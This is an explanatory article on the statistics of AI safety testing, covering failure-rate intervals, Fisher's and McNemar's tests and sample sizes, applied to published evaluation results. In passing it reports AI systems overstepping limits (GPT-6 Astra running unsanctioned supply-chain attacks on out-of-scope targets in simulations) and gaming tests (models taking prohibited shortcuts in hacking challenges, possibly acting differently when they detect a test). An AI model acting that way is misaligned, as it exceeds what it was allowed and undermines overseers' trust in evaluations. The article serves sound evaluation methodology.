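# How many repeated trials it takes to tell AI safety results apart, and why small samples support bands rather than ranks

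## What does a failure count from a safety test measure?

In an adversarial safety test, researchers place an AI model in a situation built to provoke unsafe behaviour and record whether the behaviour occurs. AI companies, government institutes and academic groups run such tests, usually on several models at once, and publish the share of attempts in which each model misbehaved. Many tests include only a few dozen attempts per model, so luck can decide part of the order when readers use those shares to rank models from safest to least safe, as they tend to do. Researchers can work out how large that part is with statistical methods for repeated trials, most of which are far older than AI.

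### From scenario to ranking

A test starts with a scenario, which is one test situation or attack prompt. It may be a written request for dangerous instructions, or a simulated company network in which the model works as an agent, taking actions with software tools over many steps. A trial is one run of one model on one scenario. A judge, who may be a person or another AI model, reads the record of the trial and labels it a failure if the model did the unsafe thing the test is meant to detect. The tester then counts each model's failures, divides by its number of trials and ranks the models by the result.

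The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of this kind in September 2026. It put OpenAI models in a simulated security exercise and looked for supply-chain attacks (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) against targets outside the permitted scope. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI's summary ranked Astra as doing this more often than earlier OpenAI models. A reader can't work out the number of runs from the percentages alone, since 1 failure in 16 runs and 63 in 1,000 both round to 6.3%.

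The share of trials that fail in a safety test is only an estimate of the failure rate, which is the share that would fail if testing continued indefinitely. When each trial is an attempt to make the model misbehave, the failure rate is called the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between the observed share and the underlying rate with two jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse. One succeeds in 65% of attempts and the other in 40%. The first jailbreak did better in those attempts, but the claim that it is the better jailbreak is about the underlying rates and needs more support than the two percentages.

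Comparing two failure rates also requires that they be the same kind of rate, and published figures often are not. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison in which one attack method scored 89% and another 31%. The 31% came from one response per prompt, while the 89% came from drawing 392 responses per prompt and having a scoring model pick the most harmful. If a prompt has a 1% chance of success on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%, so repetition alone could account for much of the difference. Unless stated otherwise, failure rates below are per single trial.

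### Why the same prompt can produce different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the more likely tokens. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so an early difference can grow. If a model gives 90% probability to an opening that leads to a refusal and 10% to one that leads to compliance, about one run in ten will start with the second.

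Such differences can grow over a long agent run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs on a standard set of software-repair tasks and found that repeated runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, then followed different solution strategies. A model's score on the whole set varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run the researchers counted. These tasks tested skill, but the same divergence could occur in safety tests.

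A model's output can vary even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token and should in theory give the same answer every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that 1,000 temperature-zero answers from one model to the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" included 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The company traced the variation to the way servers group requests into batches. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which in turn affects how the results are rounded. When the engineers removed the dependence on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

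The rounding differences are tiny and matter mainly when the model's next token is uncertain. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, measured token probabilities over repeated runs of four models and found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied appreciably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. Rounding should therefore have little effect on requests that a model is almost certain to refuse and more on borderline ones.

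*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct texts in about 24% of exact repeats at temperature zero for one model and 9% for another, but most rewordings of a refusal are still refusals. Larsen (2025) tested safety more directly in *The Instability of Safety*, sending 876 harmful prompts to four small open models 20 times each, at four temperatures with five random seeds (starting values for the random draws). A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label over the 20 runs. At temperature zero the figure was still about 5% to 12%, though some of that came from the judge labelling inconsistently. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full compliances, so a test that sent it only once could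 have recorded any of the three labels.

The models in Larsen's study had 7 to 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems, so his percentages may not apply to those systems. But for any model that samples its answers, 4 failures in 40 trials is one of many counts the same model could have produced that day.

### The binomial model and the standard error

The standard description of those possible counts is the binomial model. It assumes that every trial has the same probability p of failing and that the outcome of one trial has no bearing on another. The probability of exactly k failures in n trials is then

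P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials fail. Take a model whose true failure rate is 10% and run it 40 times. The expected count is 4, but exactly 4 failures turn up in only about 21% of such tests. In about 22% the count is 2 or lower, and in about 21% it is 6 or higher. Nothing about the model differs between those tests.

The standard error condenses this spread into one number, the typical distance between the observed share and the true rate:

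SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.10 and n = 40, the standard error is √(0.09/40) = 0.047, or 4.7 percentage points. Because n is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many trials, so 160 trials bring it down to 2.4 points. The tester does not know p and in practice uses the observed share instead. That works tolerably in the middle of the range but badly near zero, where safety results often lie, so the choice of interval method matters for small counts.

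A confidence interval uses the spread to give a range of plausible true rates. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a jailbreak test in which 75 of 150 prompts succeed. The observed share is 50%, the standard error is 4.1 points, and the 95% interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. If many teams repeated the test with fresh trials and computed intervals the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. People often misread the 95% as the probability that one particular interval contains the true rate, or as the proportion of future observed shares that will fall inside it. Any one interval either contains the true rate or does not, and giving a probability that it does would require an assumption about which rates were likely beforehand.

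The true rate is unknown in a real test, so statisticians check a method on simulated data, where they set the rate. The engineering blog of the job-search company Indeed describes such a check for a system with a true accuracy of 70%. In 2,000 simulated evaluations of 200 inputs each, 96.0% of the intervals produced by a common resampling method contained the true accuracy, close to the intended 95%.

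Both assumptions of the binomial model can fail in a safety test. Trials may be more alike than independent trials would be, and judges mislabel some of them. Either problem can make the real uncertainty larger than the formula gives.

### The rates that a count may stand for

Even a perfect interval is an interval for some particular rate, and a failure count can stand for at least three.

The narrowest quantity a failure count can measure is the failure rate at one decision point, the saved state just before a model chooses an action. In a one-message test, the decision point is the prompt, and repeating the prompt at fixed settings estimates the rate. Larsen's 8 compliances in 20 do not quite estimate it, because they mix four temperatures. An agent passes through many decision points in a single trial. Suppose half of all runs reach the moment when an attack is possible, and the model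 attacks in 20% of those runs. The rate at the decision point is 20%, while the rate for the whole scenario is 10%. Replay, which draws many fresh continuations from the saved state, estimates the rate at the decision point.

Most published tests estimate the average failure rate over a set of scenarios. If scenario i has failure rate p_i and there are m scenarios, the average is (p_1 + … + p_m)/m. One trial on each of 40 scenarios, drawn at random from a larger pool, still fits the binomial model, with p now meaning the average over the pool. But the average doesn't show how failures are spread across scenarios. A model that fails 10% of the time in every scenario has the same average as one that always fails in a tenth of the scenarios and never fails in the rest. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they raised the temperature of two Llama 2 models. The average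 success rate of single attempts stayed near 20% over most settings, while the rates of individual prompts shifted a good deal. The average is the wrong measure of risk for a user whose work resembles one particular scenario, or when an attacker can pick the weakest prompt and try again.

The public usually cares about the failure rate in deployment. This is also an average, but each situation counts in proportion to how often it arises in real use. If a model fails 50% of the time in one situation and 1% of the time in another, a test that weighs them equally gives a rate of 25.5%. But if the first situation comes up once in 10,000 uses, the deployment rate is about 1.0%. A test can also underestimate the deployment rate when real users bring situations that no tester thought of. Beyer and colleagues note that their interval of 41.7% to 58.3% accounts for chance in the choice of prompts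 from one distribution, but that real-world prompts need not come from that distribution.

Test conditions add to the gap between the test rate and the rate in ordinary use. In the supply-chain test, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, which would push the test rate above the rate in ordinary use. AISI also warned that the model might have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently, which could raise or lower the rate. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report that accompanied the model's release, OpenAI added a related caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Running more trials of the same test narrows the interval around the test rate but does not make the test more like deployment.

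### Why tests stop at a few dozen trials

Because the standard error falls slowly, reducing it much takes many more trials. These are easy to run with short prompts and small models, and Larsen collected 70,080 responses. Agent tests take more time and money. For AISI's most demanding simulated network, which tests hacking skill and not misbehaviour, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median run at 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and at 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At the GPT-6 Astra figures, forty runs would cost about $17,000 and take about 1,700 hours of running time, which could be spread over parallel machines. The network took five months to build, and the newest model got 12 attempts at it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). An earlier AISI exercise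 spread 122 runs over seven models and two networks, or about nine runs for each pairing. In its hacking challenges, AISI averaged the newer models' results over five runs.

Academic groups face the same limit when they test attacks on chatbots. Beyer and colleagues list studies that used as few as 40 or 50 prompts, which they attribute partly to scarce computing power. One widely used automated attack needs 256,000 passes through the network for each prompt. Testing also takes human labour, since somebody has to write realistic scenarios and check at least a sample of the judge's labels by hand.

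Outside evaluators are short of time as well. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to five business days of work with GPT-6 Astra before its release and received four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, at least 20 are often necessary.

### Five models, forty trials each

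In a hypothetical test of ordinary size, a tester runs five models, A to E, through 40 adversarial trials each and counts each model's failures.

| Model | Failures in 40 trials | Observed failure share | Naive rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% | 1 (safest) |
| B | 1 | 2.5% | 2 |
| C | 3 | 7.5% | 3 |
| D | 4 | 10% | 4 |
| E | 12 | 30% | 5 |

Taken at face value, the table ranks the models A, B, C, D, E from safest to least safe, with B just behind A.

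## Why can one or two extra failures in a few dozen trials be chance?

In the table of models A to E, B ranks below A because of one failure, and D ranks below C because of one more. Differences this small can easily appear between two tests of the same model. Suppose a model's true failure rate is 5% and each test has 40 trials. Under the binomial model, the two failure counts match in only about 21% of cases, so a ranking would place one test above the other in about 79%. The counts differ by two or more in about 43% of cases, and by three or more in about 19%.

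To infer true rates from counts, statisticians can calculate an interval for each model's rate or test whether two counts could have come from the same rate.

### Intervals for a single count

The textbook 95% interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, is the observed share p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

For model E, with 12 failures in 40 trials, this gives a sensible interval of 15.8% to 44.2%. For model A, the observed failure rate is zero, so the standard error is also zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, 40 trials without a failure would prove that the model never fails. For model B, the lower limit is −2.3%, which is impossible because a failure rate can't be negative.

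The Wald interval often has zero width when failures are rare. A model that fails 2% of the time has no failures in 45% of 40-trial tests (0.98^40), and in each of those tests the interval misses the true rate. Across all possible failure counts, the interval contains the true rate in about 55% of tests instead of 95%.

The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this by taking each possible true rate in turn. The tester computes the standard error that this rate would produce, and keeps the rate if the observed share lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The rates that survive form the interval, and solving for its two ends gives

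( p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²) ) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For model B, p̂ is 0.025 and z²/n is 0.096. The first two terms add up to 0.073, the term after ± is 0.068, and the divisor is 1.096, so the interval runs from 0.4% to 12.9%. With no failures at all, the lower limit is zero and the upper limit reduces to z²/(n + z²), which for model A is 3.84/43.84, or 8.8%.

| Model | Failures in 40 | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Jeffreys |
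|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 6.0% |
| B | 1 | −2.3% to 7.3% | 0.4% to 12.9% | 0.1% to 13.2% | 0.3% to 11.1% |
| C | 3 | −0.7% to 15.7% | 2.6% to 19.9% | 1.6% to 20.4% | 2.2% to 18.7% |
| D | 4 | 0.7% to 19.3% | 4.0% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 23.7% | 3.5% to 22.0% |
| E | 12 | 15.8% to 44.2% | 18.1% to 45.4% | 16.6% to 46.5% | 17.6% to 45.2% |

A failure rate of 6% lies inside the Wilson intervals of A, B, C and D alike. It lies well below E's.

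The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of standard errors. Its upper limit is the failure rate at which the observed count or a lower one would have a 2.5% probability. For model A, that means solving (1 − p)^40 = 0.025, which gives p = 8.8%. The lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or a higher one would have a 2.5% probability. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, but it is usually wider than it needs to be. When the true rate is 2%, the interval contains it in 99% of 40-trial tests, compared with 95% for the Wilson interval.

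Jeffreys' interval is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, which describes how plausible each rate is before the test, and updates it with the counts. The Jeffreys prior gives somewhat more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. After k failures in n trials, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters k + ½ and n − k + ½, and the interval is its middle 95% (with the lower limit set to zero when there are no failures). If the reader accepts the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of being inside the interval. The choice of prior matters near zero. Replacing the Jeffreys prior with a uniform one, which treats all rates as equally plausible, raises model A's upper limit from 6.0% to 8.6%.

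The Wilson interval is a good default for published tables, but its coverage can drop at very low failure rates. If the true rate is 0.4%, a single failure in 40 trials gives an interval that starts just above that rate, and coverage falls to about 85%. Those misses overstate the failure rate, which is the safer error. Clopper–Pearson suits a developer or regulator who wants to claim that a failure rate is below some limit and needs the stated confidence to hold at every possible rate. Jeffreys suits an analyst who wants a probability statement and is willing to defend a prior.

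### How badly the normal approximation does

The Wald interval relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the observed share follows a bell curve when the number of trials is large. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how far this approximation fails at the sample sizes common in tests of language models. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 datasets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Then they counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy.

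At 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and they did so less often with fewer questions. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data many times, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to 95% at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared two simulated models. They also computed intervals for real models on a 20-question test of tool use, where some textbook intervals had zero width and others extended above 100%.

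The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points at 100 questions is an average over true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. Safety tests often deal with rates near zero, where the approximation is worst. For a model that fails 1% of the time, the Wald interval contains the true rate in only about 63% of 100-trial tests and about 80% of 300-trial tests.

The authors accept that the textbook method works when its assumptions hold. They don't name a sample size at which it becomes safe, because that size depends on the case and is hard to know beforehand. They argue for dropping the method in small tests because the alternatives take only a line or two of code and do no worse on large tests.

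### Fisher's exact test, step by step

To compare two models, a tester can assume that they have the same failure rate and calculate the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. This probability is the p-value. By convention, researchers call two models separated when it is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.62 means that models with the same failure rate would produce a result at least this extreme 62% of the time, not that there is a 62% chance the two rates are equal.

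Ronald Fisher's exact test calculates the p-value by counting. Model B failed 1 of 40 trials and model C failed 3 of 40, for a total of 4 failures in 80 trials. If the models share one failure rate, those 4 failures are equally likely to fall on any 4 of the 80 trials, and there are 1,581,580 ways to choose them. The tester counts how many of those ways give each split of failures between B and C.

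| Failures of B | Failures of C | Number of ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 91,390 | 5.8% |
| 1 | 3 | 395,200 | 25.0% |
| 2 | 2 | 608,400 | 38.5% |
| 3 | 1 | 395,200 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 0 | 91,390 | 5.8% |

The second row is the observed result. It can happen in 40 × 9,880 ways, with 40 choices for B's one failure and 9,880 for C's three. To get the p-value, the tester adds the probabilities of every split that is no more probable than the observed one, which is every row except the even split. The sum is about 0.62. For A against B, with 0 failures against 1, the p-value is 1, because the single failure had to occur in one model or the other.

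If two models each run 40 trials and one has no failures, the p-value is 0.24 when the other has three failures, 0.12 when it has four, 0.055 when it has five and 0.026 when it has six. Only the last is below the conventional threshold of 0.05. From 25 trials per model upward, six failures against zero is the minimum needed to meet that threshold, even with 1,000 trials each. This is because, if two models have the same failure rate and the same number of trials, each failure is about equally likely to come from either model. The chance that all the failures come from the same model is then about 2 × (½)^5, or 0.063, for five failures and 0.031 for six. The exact probabilities are slightly lower in small tests, so five failures are enough at up to 24 trials per model. Larger tests still help because a model that really is worse will produce more failures in them.

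The gap must be larger when the better model also has failures. At 40 trials each, a model with 1 failure can be told apart from one with 8 but not from one with 7. If the better model has 2 failures, the other must have at least 9. With 3 the threshold is 11, and with 4 it is 12. The smallest gap that separates two models in this part of the range is therefore six to eight failures.

In the five-model example, none of the six pairs among A, B, C and D is separated. A and D come closest to being separated, with a p-value of 0.12. Model E is separated from all four, with p-values below 0.001 against A, about 0.001 against B, 0.02 against C and 0.048 against D. The result against D is marginal, and a tester who compares all ten pairs would need a stricter threshold than 0.05.

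### The objection that Fisher's test is too strict

Statisticians have long complained that Fisher's test is conservative: it produces false alarms less often than the stated 5%, but misses more real differences. If two models both fail 10% of the time and each gets 40 trials, the test wrongly finds a difference in about 1.7% of cases. If both fail 5% of the time, it does so in about 0.4%. These rates are low because the test treats the total number of failures across both models as fixed. When that total is five or fewer, no split of the failures can bring the p-value below 0.05 at this sample size.

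Barnard's test treats only the number of trials per model as fixed, which is closer to what a tester controls. The analyst computes the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one for every failure rate the models could share, then reports the largest. This takes more computing than Fisher's test but usually detects more real differences. For 0 against 5 failures in 40 trials each, Barnard's p-value is between 0.02 and 0.03, while Fisher's is 0.055, so a tester using Barnard's test would call the two models separated. For 1 against 3 failures, Barnard's p-value is still above 0.3.

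A Bayesian comparison directly estimates the probability that one model has a higher failure rate than another. Bowyer and colleagues recommend starting from a uniform prior for each model, drawing many pairs of plausible rates from the two updated distributions, and counting how often one model's rate is higher. The probability that the second model has the higher failure rate is 98.7% for 0 against 5, 82% for B against C, and 75% for A against B. They also cite an old result that explains why Fisher's test is strict. The test matches a Bayesian analysis with very lopsided priors, which assume near-perfect performance from the first model and the worst from the second.

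The 82% probability that B is safer than C is useful to a buyer who must choose between them today with no other information, but it is weak support for a published claim that B is safer. A reader who accepted many claims at that level would be wrong about nearly one in five. The 82% also depends on the uniform prior, under which a failure rate of 50% is as plausible as one of 1%, and the two models are unrelated even when they are successive versions of one system. Under a prior in which related models tend to behave alike, the 82% would be closer to 50%.

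The choice of test therefore matters for results like 0 failures against 5, so testers should choose the method before seeing the data. It makes no practical difference for a gap of one or two failures in 40 trials, because none of the three methods can tell such results apart.

### Why overlapping intervals can mislead

Readers often compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap, which can miss a statistically significant difference. In the example, D's Wilson interval ends at 23.1% and E's starts at 18.1%, but even Fisher's test, which is strict, gives a p-value of 0.048, below the usual 0.05 threshold.

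The overlap check demands too large a gap. Two intervals are clear of each other only if the observed shares differ by more than the two margins of error added together. But it would take bad luck in opposite directions for both estimates to be off by their full margins at once. The standard error of a difference is accordingly smaller than the sum of the two standard errors:

SE of difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

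For D and E, the standard errors are 4.7 and 7.2 percentage points. The overlap check adds them and multiplies by 1.96, so it requires a gap of about 23.5 points. The correct formula gives a combined standard error of 8.7 points, which requires a gap of 17.0. The observed gap of 20 points is large enough by the correct formula but too small by the overlap check.

An interval for the difference is more informative than either check. The textbook version has the same faults as the Wald interval, but Robert Newcombe's 1998 method uses the Wilson limits instead. To get the lower end, the tester finds the distance from the higher share down to its lower limit and the distance from the lower share up to its upper limit. The tester then squares both distances, adds them, takes the square root and subtracts the result from the observed gap. For D and E, the interval runs from 2.3 to 36.6 points,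 so E is probably worse, but how much worse is very uncertain. For B and C, it runs from −6.5 to 17.5 points, so C could be considerably worse than B or somewhat better.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that two models differ because one's observed share falls outside the other's interval. B's Wilson interval starts at 0.4% and A's observed share is 0%, so by this check A would be safer than B because of one failure. This ignores the uncertainty in A's true rate, since A's own interval reaches 8.8%. Intervals that do not overlap are good evidence of a difference. When they overlap, the reader has to look at the difference directly.

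### Published results put to the test

In AISI's simulated corporate network "The Last Ones", a model must complete a 32-step attack. The test measures skill, so it counts successes rather than failures, but the arithmetic is the same. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) then reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and called it nearly as good. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 1 for this difference, so the results gave no reason to put either model ahead. In a later post AISI gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10, the same as Mythos Preview's.

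The later post also reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint (a saved version) of Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* counts that score among the biggest gains and reports that the older checkpoint managed "only" 3 out of 10. Two checkpoints of equal skill could easily have produced these scores. Fisher's p-value is 0.37, and the Wilson intervals overlap, at 10.8% to 60.3% for the older checkpoint and 31.3% to 83.2% for the newer. The improvement may well be real, since the newer checkpoint also finished a second network, in 3 of 10 attempts, that no model had finished before.

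AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports a clearer result, with attacks in 29.2% of GPT-6 Astra's runs and 6.3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) describe the test's design in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They had a model write 100 scenarios, put the ten that had most often provoked Astra in early testing into a separate subset, and used the other 90 to measure behaviour across the full range. They ran each scenario five times, so the 90 scenarios gave 450 runs per model.

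Neither percentage is a whole number of runs out of 450, so the exact denominators must have been different. But chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the two models over a wide range of possible denominators. At about 450 runs each, the counts would be roughly 131 attacks against 28, and chance is not a plausible explanation. At 48 runs each, 14 against 3 would also round to the published percentages, and Fisher's p-value would be 0.006. Even 32 runs each, with 9 against 2, would give 0.043. Repeated runs of one scenario tend to resemble each other, so 450 runs carry less information than 450 separate scenarios would. On the most pessimistic assumption, that each scenario counts as a single trial, the counts are about 26 against 6 in 90, with a p-value below 0.001.

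The result of zero attacks for GPT-5.5 is less certain. Souly and colleagues write that the behaviour became progressively more common over recent releases, but they tested GPT-5.5 on a smaller subset of scenarios and say only that they expect its results to be indicative. If that subset had produced 50 runs, the upper Wilson limit for zero attacks would be 7.1%, above the 6.3% observed for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence that Astra attacks more often than Sol is strong, but the evidence that Sol attacks more often than GPT-5.5 depends on how many runs GPT-5.5 had.

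In the same paper, Astra attacked in 26 of 50 runs under the standard instructions, on the ten scenarios that had provoked it most. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attacked in 4 of 49. About fifty runs on each side were enough to give a Fisher's p-value below 0.00001. The comparison is fair because both sets of instructions were tested on the same scenarios. Using those scenarios to compare Astra with another model would be unfair, because the researchers had picked them for Astra's failures.

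A few runs are enough to tell two models apart when one always succeeds and the other always fails. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that on AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Compared with 12 successes in 12 runs, just two failures in two runs by Sol would give a p-value of 0.011. But these results don't show which Astra model is more reliable, since their Wilson intervals are 76% to 100% and 74% to 100%.

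Even hundreds of runs may not separate neighbours in a ranking when their rates are close. AISI also measured how often five models broke the rules of its hacking challenges, such as by taking prohibited shortcuts. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. All five percentages are consistent with 475 runs per model. If each model had 475 runs, the highest and lowest rates can be told apart (p < 0.01), but no two neighbouring rates can (p > 0.2 for every pair).

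## How many trials are needed to separate two models?

The number of trials needed to separate two models depends on how far apart their true failure rates are and how close those rates are to zero. Four runs per model are enough when one model always succeeds and the other always fails, but 475 runs per model were too few to separate models ranked next to each other in AISI's rule-breaking results. Testers don't know the true rates in advance, so they choose the smallest gap worth detecting and calculate how many trials would probably be enough to detect it.

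### Power and the sample-size formula

Statistical power is the probability that a test separates two models whose true failure rates differ by a stated amount. The usual target is 80%, so one test in five misses the difference.

Suppose two models have true failure rates p₁ and p₂, write q for 1 − p, and give each model n trials. The observed gap then varies around the true gap with a standard error of

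√((p₁q₁ + p₂q₂) / n)

The test separates the models when the observed gap is larger than 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would clear that threshold only half the time. On a bell curve, 80% of results lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below the centre. To clear the threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

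n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁q₁ + p₂q₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

| True failure rates | Trials per model, by the formula | Trials per model, for Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 59 | 72 |
| 10% and 20% | 197 | 219 |
| 5% and 10% | 432 | 474 |
| 2.5% and 7.5% | 295 | 336 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,316 | 2,515 |

The middle column uses unrounded multipliers. The last column adds a standard approximate correction for the strictness of Fisher's test. Raising the target power from 80% to 90% increases every figure in the middle column by about a third.

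In the three rows where one model fails twice as often as the other, the number of trials varies more than tenfold, but the expected number of failures hardly changes. It is 20 to 23 for the better model and about twice that for the worse one. At low failure rates, nearly all the information comes from the failures, and most of the trials are needed only to produce enough of them.

Models B and C had 1 and 3 failures in 40 trials each. If their true rates were the observed 2.5% and 7.5%, the standard error of the gap would be 4.8 points. The true gap of 5 points would be 1.03 standard errors, well short of 1.96, and the formula gives a power of about 18%. This is too high because the bell curve is a poor approximation for such small counts. Adding up the exact binomial probabilities of every result that is significant under Fisher's test gives a power of about 3%.

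This calculation shows that 40 trials were unlikely to separate models with rates like these. It can't show whether B and C really differ, because power computed from an observed gap is the p-value in another form. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, warns against using observed power that way and applies the formula to observed gaps only to judge whether a benchmark is large enough to detect gaps of that size.

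### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

When a test with low power finds a significant difference, the observed gap is usually larger than the true one. At 40 trials per model, the smallest gap that can be significant under Fisher's test is six failures, or 15 percentage points. If the true gap between B and C is 5 points, any significant result that shows C doing worse overstates the gap at least threefold. The average gap across such results is about 16.5 points.

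If 100 teams ran this test, about three would get a significant result. If only those three published, readers would see a consistent and badly inflated gap. The exaggeration shrinks as power rises, because gaps near the true size then also reach significance. At 80% power, the average overstatement is about 12%.

### What a clean record can prove

A developer often wants to show that a single model's failure rate is below some limit. If the model fails at rate p, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. As with the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, the tester finds the rate at which this probability is 5% and rules out every higher rate with one-sided 95% confidence. That rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

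| Claim, at one-sided 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Failure rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Model A's 40 trials without a failure give a one-sided 95% upper limit of 7.2% on its failure rate. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson limit is higher, at 8.8%, because it allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side instead of 5% on one.

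A model can have a true failure rate below the 1% limit and still not pass a test that requires 299 trials without a failure. If its true rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of passing. To have an 80% chance, its true rate must be about 1 in 1,300. A developer who plans for exactly 299 trials is therefore relying on the model being much safer than the claim requires.

A claim that is ten times stricter costs about ten times as much to test. At $429 a run, the median for GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest network, 2,995 trials would cost about $1.3 million. Evaluators need other methods for failures too rare to detect reliably in that many trials. All these figures assume independent trials, so 299 repeats of one scenario support a claim only about that scenario.

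### Trials for a chosen interval width

A tester who wants to report a rate to within a given margin can turn the standard error formula round. For a 95% interval of plus or minus w,

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

| Expected failure rate | ±5 points | ±2 points | ±1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 139 | 865 | 3,458 |
| 30% | 323 | 2,017 | 8,068 |
| 50% | 385 | 2,401 | 9,604 |

A tester who has no estimate of the rate can plan for 50%, which needs the most trials. The formula is based on the Wald interval, so it is unreliable when the margin is close to the rate. For rates that low, it is better to plan around an upper limit.

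### Running both models on the same scenarios

The sample-size formula treats the two models' trials as unrelated. If both models run on the same scenarios, the tester can compare them scenario by scenario, which removes some of the variation caused by differences in difficulty.

McNemar's test, from 1947, does this by counting only the scenarios on which the models disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of video question-answering systems, explains that a case both systems get right, or both get wrong, carries no information about which is better. If the models are equally safe, each disagreement is equally likely to go against either one, like a coin toss.

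Suppose D and E ran on the same 40 scenarios, where D failed 4 and E failed 12. If E failed every scenario that D failed, there are 8 disagreements, all in scenarios that only E failed, and the p-value is 2 × (½)^8, or 0.008. If the models failed entirely different scenarios, there are 16 disagreements, 12 where only E failed and 4 where only D failed, and the p-value is 0.08. Fisher's test, which uses only the totals, gave 0.048, so pairing strengthens the evidence in the first case and weakens it in the second.

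Pairing does not help separate B from C. Even if C also failed the one scenario that B failed, only two disagreements would remain, and the p-value would be 0.5. McNemar's test needs at least six disagreements, all in one direction, to give a p-value below 0.05.

The paired version of the sample-size formula replaces p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ with

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ − 2ρ√(p₁q₁p₂q₂)

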